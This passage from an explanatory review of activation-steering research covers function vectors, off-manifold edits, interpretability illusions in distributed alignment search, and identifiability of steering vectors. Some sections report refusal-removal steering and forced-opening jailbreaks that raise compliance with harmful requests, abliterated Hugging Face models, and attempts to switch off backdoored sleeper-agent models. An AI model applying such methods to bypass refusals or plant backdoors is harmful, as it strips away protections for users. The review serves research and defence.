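The researchers also traced how the edited value reached the next answer. In Q8, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94 percent of the model's preference for the edited state. In D8, they had to block four connections to remove 69 percent.

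These results are strong evidence that the model computes from the edited value. However, in both groups, flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it afterwards, so the predicted answer is always the opposite of the original. An edit that reversed the next answer for some other reason would therefore pass the same tests. That explanation seems unlikely, because the edit pushes the activation in opposite directions for 0 and 1, but a variable with three or more values would allow a stricter test.

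Most tasks have no rules that determine the right continuation. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, propose a test that doesn't need them. They record the activation for a passage, append follow-up operations, such as comparing two items or updating a value, and treat two activations as equivalent only if the model's response to each operation is nearly the same for both. Two activations that produce the same immediate answer may still fail this test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3 8B, one compact code shared by all the operations described the responses more concisely than a separate code for each. Ma and colleagues also tried the method on 16 small networks whose internal organisation they knew. It classified 14 correctly, but it attributed a shared code to one of the 12 networks that had none.

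### Function vectors

Shih and colleagues had trained their model in a way that created the register. To find out whether ordinary steering also works by writing a value that the model then uses, they studied function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed these vectors while studying in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Given "dog → perro, cat → gato, house →", for instance, a model can work out that it should translate into Spanish. Todd and colleagues recorded the average output of each attention head over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might go with "gato", which hides the task. On the shuffled prompts, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the correct prompts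 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs ā of the heads that raised it most:

v = Σ ā (over the selected heads)

Todd and colleagues selected ten heads in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. Adding the vector at the final token, about a third of the way through the layers, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1 to 90.8 percent with shuffled examples and from 5.5 to 57.5 percent with no examples. Adding the layer's average activation instead gave 79.5 percent with shuffled examples and 9.5 percent with none. These figures cover only questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten correct examples. The effect fell sharply when they added the vector in late layers, which suggested to them that the vector triggers further computation and does not supply the answer directly.

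Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for flipping the hidden bit in their Q8 model. It produced the intended next state in 64.3 percent of new examples, fairly close to the 80 percent from the register edit. But the change it made to the activation was 2.19 times as long as the register edit's, and the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.254. Between 5.7 and 13.4 percent of the vector's squared length lay within the 16 register directions. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector did not write directly into the register, although later layers might have converted it into a register write.

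The register could have played a larger role than this conclusion suggests. Multiplying the cosine similarity by the relative length gives 0.254 × 2.19, or about 0.56, so a typical function-vector edit contained roughly half of a register edit, plus a much larger push in other directions. Steering with only the push in those other directions would show whether the register component was responsible for the effect.

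### The correspondence hypothesis

Shih and colleagues' correspondence hypothesis is that a successful function vector works by recreating the activation the model produces when it does the task on its own. If this is true, copying that activation into a run on a shuffled prompt should restore the model's performance on the task. The vector should also still work when its length is at most that of the difference between that activation and the one from the shuffled prompt.

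They tested both predictions on word tasks, in ordinary models without the special training. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. For each model, they used separate data to choose a task, layer and strength at which steering worked well. They then ran 64 new prompts, each in a correct and a shuffled version, and edited only the final token of the shuffled prompt.

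Their score starts from the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They measured how much each edit raised this difference and divided the result by the rise from a reference edit, which copied the natural activation at the chosen layer and every later layer:

normalised effect = (mean gain from the edit) / (mean gain from the reference edit)

The reference edit led to the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models, as expected, because the activation after the last layer completely determines the prediction for the next token. The reference is useful for comparison, but it is not evidence about any single layer.

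| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at every later layer | 1 | 1 |
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Both predictions failed. Copying the natural activation at one layer gave less than 2 percent of the reference effect, and so did the function vector at natural size. At their working strengths, the vectors gave 54 and 82 percent of the reference effect, but they were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues call these edits unnatural only because of their size, and do not claim to have proved that no prompt could produce the steered activation.

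Since the vectors were so long, the researchers also checked whether any push of that length would have done the same.

| Direction, scaled to the length of the function vector | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
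| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the one built for the past tense. Comparison with a matched random direction alone would not have revealed this, because the random direction had a much weaker effect in Qwen. These results may not reflect a general difference between the two models, since the task, layer and strength also differed.

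In another test, Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to either of two arbitrary labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93 percent of cases and Llama in 70 percent. The effect of steering did not follow the assignment, and part of the effect stayed with the same label whichever answer that label stood for. The vectors were therefore not a general signal for "the correct answer".

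### Limits of copying at one layer

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and copied only the final token's activation. The task could have been present at another layer or spread across several tokens. Li and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem in their work on Othello. They edited activations at a chosen layer and every later one, because the later layers would otherwise use board information that the edit had not changed.

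The choice of layer may matter most. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads in later layers. If the final token normally gets its information about the task from those heads, its activation at layer 7 or 8 would contain little of that information, and copying the activation could not restore the task. The vectors were also far larger than the heads' normal contribution, because the researchers multiplied the sum of the heads' average outputs by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama.

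Copying an activation at a single layer can work very well elsewhere in a model. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) copied a natural activation from a prompt with examples into a prompt that contained only a new question. They tested different layers on separate data and used the best one, which was in the middle of the network. Across 18 simple tasks and several open models, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt.

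When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and copied in the activation for another, the model performed the copied task with 77 to 95 percent accuracy in three pairs of tasks, even though the examples contradicted it. The shuffled examples are therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure in the later experiment.

Shih and colleagues' results are still evidence against the idea that their vectors recreated the natural activation at the layer where they were added. The results do not show that natural activations are generally too weak to redirect a model, or that a function vector never resembles a natural activation.

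### What later layers do with the push

Even if steering produces an unnatural activation, later layers could transform it into a natural one. Shih and colleagues tested for this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In 14 cases across the two models, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, other vectors of the same size had also begun to affect the answer. The effect therefore depended on the added vector for most of the computation, though the test does not show how later layers used it.

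A more direct comparison suggests that steered activations do become somewhat more natural in later layers. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how far steered activations were from those produced by a prompt asking for the same behaviour. They divided this distance by the distance between the prompted and unsteered activations, so a value above 1 means steering moved the model further from the prompted state. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, single-layer steering gave values above 1 at the edited layer and below 1 in later layers, so the later layers brought the activations part of the way towards the prompted state. Other models and traits showed similar trends.

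The extent of this change may depend on the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, examined steered activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens rank highest there. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, steering towards naming an object's colour raised the share of cases with the right answer among the top ten tokens from 1.2 to 91.8 percent. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards naming a country's capital reached 88 percent accuracy, but the right answer was among the top ten in at most 7.8 percent of cases at any intermediate layer. Llama's later layers may have barely changed their representation of the answer, or they may have encoded it in a form the logit lens cannot read.

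Steering can also resemble prompting in its effect on behaviour, whatever happens to the activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as reflecting a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. In their account, examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes how likely the concept was before any evidence:

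log odds of the concept = log prior odds (shifted by steering) + evidence from the examples

They fitted this formula to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of persona questions, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The fit covers only outputs, so a vector could shift the odds just as more examples would and still produce activations that those examples never produce.

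## Can steering create an effect that the model never produces by itself?

An edit can put a model into a state that no input would produce. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, for example, were many times longer than the natural changes they stood in for. If a behaviour appears only in such a state, the experiment shows only that researchers can make the model produce it. A developer who just wants to change the behaviour may accept such an edit, but it could have side effects that ordinary tests miss.

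### States that no prompt can produce

A model has a finite vocabulary and reads a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer and token, each prompt produces exactly one activation. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore separate points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly equaling the activation of any prompt.

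In their proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation for some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case.

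The proof assumes that the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, that its initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. Under these assumptions, the result covers random vectors and difference-in-means vectors. A researcher could choose a vector that reproduces one prompt's activation exactly, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token.

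This result is weaker than it may seem, because an unreachable activation can still be very close to a natural one. Similarly, a thermometer that displays tenths of a degree never shows 20.03, but it can show 20.0. The theorem applies at every steering strength above zero, including strengths too small to change any answer. By the same reasoning, the average of two natural activations is almost surely unreachable too. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

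Experiments on three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters give a partial answer. The researchers used an inversion algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. The algorithm recovered the prompts from natural activations, but it failed at the first token when the researchers had steered the model to stop refusing or to adopt an "evil" persona. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths, and the model answered that prompt normally. Steering had therefore not moved the activations close to those of another prompt of the same length. However, the distances between steered and natural activations were not compared with a natural baseline, such as the distance between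 two paraphrases, so they do not show how unusual the steered activations were for later layers.

The theorem also applies only to activations, not behaviour. A prompt can still produce the same answer as steering through a different activation. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This does not conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which combines steering and examples, because that formula describes only outputs.

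In a simpler attack, the researchers forced replies to begin with the word "Here". Llama 3 8B complied with 3.8 percent of 572 harmful requests normally, 92.8 percent after the forced opening, and 99 percent under steering. A version trained to withstand disturbances to its activations complied with none after the forced opening, but with 91 percent under steering. So success with steering is poor evidence about what a user could achieve with text alone.

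### Steering along a curve

If an unreachable activation is not a problem in itself, it is more useful to ask whether an edited activation stays in the region where the model's natural activations lie. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using concepts whose values have a known order. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28.

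To find the region, they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, averaged those that shared a correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve was a loop with the days in order. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also formed a loop, because the model gave most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days. They then compared two paths from a starting activation h₀ to a final activation h₁, with t running from 0 to 1:

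straight path: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved path: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two activations along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation. The straight path is ordinary additive steering at increasing strength. The curved path moves through the days in between.

An idealised circle shows why the two paths differ. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87), so it does not clearly stand for any day.

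Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each path. On the curved path, probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint, in some tasks, unrelated tokens became more likely than any value of the concept. The table gives the average distance between the outputs along each path and the curve of natural outputs.

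| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also worked backwards by choosing a path along the curve of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the curved path (R² = 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match) better than the straight path (R² = 0.42). In another test, the model learned a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words from examples in its prompt. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the column but barely changed the row.

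The points on these curves are averages and interpolations, so by the reasoning above no prompt would produce them exactly. They still gave fairly natural outputs, which supports the view that an edit can be harmless even if no prompt would produce it. The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same natural averages, so the straight path's problems arise in between. The method needs a concept whose values researchers can order and average. Weekdays meet that condition, but sycophancy and refusal have no equally obvious set of values.

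### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

A steered model can produce a natural output through a mechanism it doesn't use on its own. The best-known example involves distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction instead of calculating it from averages. Researchers take pairs of inputs that differ in one variable and patch activations along a candidate direction from one run into the other. They then adjust the direction by gradient descent until the output is what it should be if only that variable had changed.

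*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden neurons to show how a direction can pass this test for the wrong reason. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times neuron 1, plus 2 times neuron 2, plus 1 times neuron 3, which equals x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output.

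Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, where the hidden activation is (5, 0, 5).

| What the patch copies | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. Its projection is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The change to neuron 1 doesn't affect the output, but the patch gives neuron 2 a value it never has on any input, and this contributes 4 to the output. The network gives the expected answer of 5, although neuron 3 still has a value of 1.

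Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one test sentence, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over some milk, and the model must name the recipient, Mary. To do this, it relies partly on which name came first. DAS found a direction in the feed-forward network of layer 8 that seemed to carry this information. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, but patching the network's entire hidden activation increased that preference by 8 percent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next matrix's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. At least three quarters of the activation's dimensions are disconnected in this way, so a search could find many such directions.

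### Is it an illusion?

Developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the same removal test to neuron 3, which plainly carries the signal in the toy network. Removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect, so the test would wrongly reject neuron 3.

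That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is rescaled to length one, patching along it gives the full output of 5. But the remainder of the illusory direction points the same way, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps two fifths of its effect, which is more than neuron 3 keeps. The objection therefore still holds in a different form, which is that the test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network whether or not the remainders are rescaled.

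Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in the toy network depend on treating the three neurons as the basic units. If the axes were rotated, the illusory direction would be the one that carries the signal. They argue that this reinterpretation is less plausible in a real model, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2, because patching along the layer 8 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. In their own run, a DAS direction in the residual stream succeeded in 70 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself.

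Researchers disagree about what such a direction would show even if the evidence for it were strong. Wu and colleagues would call it "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That reasonably describes what the network can compute, but it does not support the claim that GPT-2 normally uses the direction, because copying the entire hidden activation, with all its natural variation, did not change the answer in the same way.

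### Harmless and pernicious departures

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls off-manifold edits divergent and distinguishes harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless to a claim if later computation ignores it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that the researchers did not test.

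The problem is not limited to trained directions, since the paper's example uses an ordinary difference in means. A small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative, and it answers A if their outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit adds the first two numbers of an activation and subtracts the last two. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B, so the third unit outputs zero for all four. The difference in means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

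| B activation | After adding the vector | Outputs of the three units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The vector changes the answer to A for both inputs. For one input it works through the first unit, which also responds to a natural A input, and for the other it works only through the silent unit. Reporting only the 100 percent success rate would hide this difference.

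Grant and colleagues then add a third class, C, and a number that represents context. The edited network switches from A to C once this number exceeds 0.75, whereas the unedited network never answers C when the number is below 1. Tests that only used values below 0.75 would miss this change. This matters even to a developer who doesn't care which pathway an edit uses, because the edit could cause unexpected behaviour in a new context.

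Grant and colleagues found divergence in several common methods, including mean-difference patching and DAS. They reduced the divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. A small penalty did not lower accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They stress that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

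Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify edits that succeed through pathways the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and kept them inactive on every benchmark prompt. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful edits depended on them. The tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs.

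They scored each measure by how often it gave a higher value to an edit that succeeded through a planted pathway than to one that succeeded without it, so chance is 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The edits that worked through the planted pathway, the wrong mechanism, were therefore, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successful edits. This means that closeness at the edited layer does not guarantee that an edit works through a natural mechanism.

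A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

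The same study gives some evidence of how often hidden pathways matter in practice. When planted pathways of the more visible kind were present, DAS used them, and they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried the signal, about 30 percent of its remaining successes on the verb task showed signs of a hidden pathway. These figures suggest that hidden pathways are uncommon in ordinary edits but that optimisation can find them, although the test would miss pathways made up of unusual combinations.

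### The whole activation as a reference

Researchers can also compare a learned direction with whole-state patching, which is activation patching of the entire activation and involves no learning. It transfers everything the network computed at that location and adds nothing. A learned direction often has a larger effect, and benchmarks have counted this as a sign of success. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of an activation can have more effect than the whole.

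Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output score for a small change in each number. To first order, meaning that terms in the square of Δ and beyond are ignored, patching along a direction d has this effect:

effect of d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split Δ along a complete set of directions at right angles to one another, the effects of the parts add up to w · Δ, the effect of the whole activation. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

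The three-neuron network is linear, so it shows this exactly. Neuron 3 and the illusory direction each raise the output by 4. The remaining direction, (1/√2, −1/√2, 0), is perpendicular to both and lowers the output by 4. The total is 4, the same as for the whole activation.

In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, changing the input alters only the first number, so Δ = (1, 0). The output depends equally on both numbers, so w = (1, 1). The best direction for a large effect lies halfway between Δ and w.

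| What the patch copies | Change in the activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction at right angles to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction gains its extra 0.207 by changing the second number, which the input does not change. It has a larger effect than the whole activation but represents what the input does less accurately. If w were (0, 1), the whole activation would have no effect but the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5, which is the simplest form of the dormant-pathway illusion.

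An objective that rewards ever larger effects will select a direction whose effect the model never produces by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final activation before the output scores, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more likely. With this loss, the median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the input, depending on the model. The researchers then kept the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error that targets the effect of changing the input. The median difference from that effect was then 3.0 percent.

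Earlier in the network, the choice of training target matters more, because one token at one layer usually carries only part of the effect. In six smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training with a squared error toward the full effect of the input also exceeded the whole-state effect at these locations, but training toward each location's own whole-state effect gave a result close to that effect. A difference in means, which involves no training, also stayed close, with 0.88 times the whole-state effect in total.

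Much of the excess came from attention. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the effect of copying the whole activation. The learned directions could make later tokens attend more to the edited token, even where copying the whole activation did not. By contrast, the refusal steering that Cheng and colleagues studied kept most of its effect when they held attention scores fixed.

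### A check for reported effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the text at the same layer, and give a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio of the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence.
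3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

They also repeat the learned edit with attention held fixed in every case. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B as it judges the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the whole input with a review of the opposite sentiment.

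| Location | Whole-state effect | DAS effect | Ratio | DAS effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final activation before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | – | 0.01 |

Whole-state patching has a larger effect at "sweet" in layer 8 than at "cherished" in layer 10. DAS effects have the opposite order, so a map of them alone would make "cherished" look more important.

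The check measures the size of an effect but doesn't show how the network produces it. In the three-neuron network, neuron 3 and the illusory direction both have a ratio of exactly 1, so both would pass. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful had an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream, so a ratio above 1 does not prove that a direction is wrong. Whole-state patching can also miss an effect that the network spreads over several tokens.

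Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering by addition, which has no second run to supply a reference. The result for difference-in-means vectors is reassuring only for patching along them, because adding such a vector at a freely chosen strength can move an activation much further. They also raise the possibility that an edit trained to suppress a behaviour as a safeguard could work through a route the model does not normally use, and leave the model's own route to the behaviour in place. Nobody has yet tested this with a reference from a second run.

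## Does a vector that works stand for the concept it was built from?

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the examples they built it from. For example, they call the difference between a model's mean activations on formal and casual text "the formality vector". Even if adding this vector makes the model's text more formal, other vectors might have the same effect, and this one might contain much besides formality. An edit that keeps activations close to natural ones can also work for a reason that has little to do with the concept it is named after.

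### Three controls

Any large enough push disturbs the later layers, and a disturbed model may refuse less or drop a habit simply because it is working badly. Matched random controls show how much of the change comes from the size of the push alone, so the researcher can subtract it:

specific effect = effect of v − average effect of random vectors as long as v

Individual random vectors vary, so a stable average requires several. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used five in the main tests of *What Does Activation Steering Control?*

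Random vectors can be too weak a baseline, because later layers may barely react to most directions. In an experiment on multiple-choice questions, Gao and colleagues therefore also built random vectors by adding up real activations with random weights and keeping only the part that strongly affected the choice between answer letters. These vectors changed the model's distribution of answers almost as much as the steering component they were matched to (0.091 against 0.103 on a standard measure of distance between distributions). But they raised the probability of the target letter by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the steering component. So the steering component's direction mattered in this experiment, not just how strongly the model reacted to it.

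Another control is to reverse the vector's sign. The vector −v has the same length as v and lies along the same line, so an effect that comes from damage should be similar for both, whereas an effect that depends on the direction should reverse. In the betting experiment described earlier, the average bet rose under both signs, which is evidence that the effect didn't depend on the direction. Gao and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a method that edits selected attention heads. Their edit raised the preference for the target answer by 7.54 units of log-likelihood. Reversing every direction gave a result 14.13 units lower than that, so the reversed edit lowered the preference by almost as much as the original raised it. This control tells us little when a behaviour is already absent, because it cannot fall further. It also can't show that a vector has been misnamed, since a vector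 that favours the letter C reverses just as cleanly as one that favours whatever C stands for.

A third control uses vectors built the same way for an unrelated concept. These share features with the tested vector that random vectors lack, such as traces of the prompt format or of the model's preparation to answer. In the word tasks of Shih and colleagues, Qwen's past-tense vector easily beat a random vector but did no better than a vector for a different task.

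### A probe direction against a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Backdoors are a practical concern on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 9,000 models there have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the model's refusal direction. Most of these models come from individuals, and all have altered weights, so a user cannot easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

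In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for a probe that detects sleeper agents, which are models with such hidden behaviour. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. Without that comparison, every backdoor that stopped working when the model was steered along the probe direction would have looked like a success for the probe.

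A direction built from the trigger worked better. This is some evidence of specificity, but it does not establish what the direction stands for. Steering against it might suppress the backdoor's behaviour or only stop later layers from detecting the trigger. The direction also has limited practical use, because a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

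### Many vectors with one effect

Even a vector that beats every control may not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector without further assumptions. Their argument uses the matrix J from the discussion of null results, which turns a small edit into changes in token scores:

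scores with steering ≈ scores without steering + αJv

Suppose some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple β of it to the steering vector then changes nothing:

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

The vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J, which has d − rank(J) dimensions if an activation has d numbers. If that is at least one, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. The steering vector is then non-identifiable, meaning that we cannot tell from the outputs which of these vectors is the right one.

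A small example shows how different such vectors can look. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens. The first token's score rises by the sum of the first two numbers, and the second token's score rises by the third number.

| Vector added | Change in first score | Change in second score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
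| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, −1) | 2 | −1 |

The first two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, yet they have identical effects. Every vector with this effect equals (1, 1, 1) plus some multiple of (1, −1, 0). The outputs therefore determine the part of the steering vector that later computation responds to, and leave open only how much of the inert direction (1, −1, 0) is added to it. The last row shows that a vector of the same length in a different direction can have a different effect. So the theorem means that a working vector may include inert parts, but it gives no reason to think that any direction would work. This could help explain why the dissimilar refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared acted through largely the same connections.

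The size of the null space in a real model is uncertain. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000, and one column for each of the d numbers in an activation, usually a few thousand, so its shape does not guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that its effective rank, which ignores very weak effects, is far below d. If so, the equality is only approximate. J also depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

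Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore, from how activations vary over 200 prompts. By their measure, the variation filled about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. But later layers can depend on a direction even if activations rarely vary along it. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the dormant neuron never varied on natural inputs, and the output still depended on it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore.

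### Two weak vectors also look equivalent

To test the theory, Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as formality, politeness and truthfulness. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one and compared the text the model wrote with and without it. They measured the difference in trait scores with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Most differences were small, and they stayed fairly small when the prompts changed topic or genre.

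For truthfulness and agreeableness, though, the effect size d reached about 0.7 on familiar prompts, conventionally between medium and large. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for those traits. That explanation is doubtful because d is divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make it smaller.

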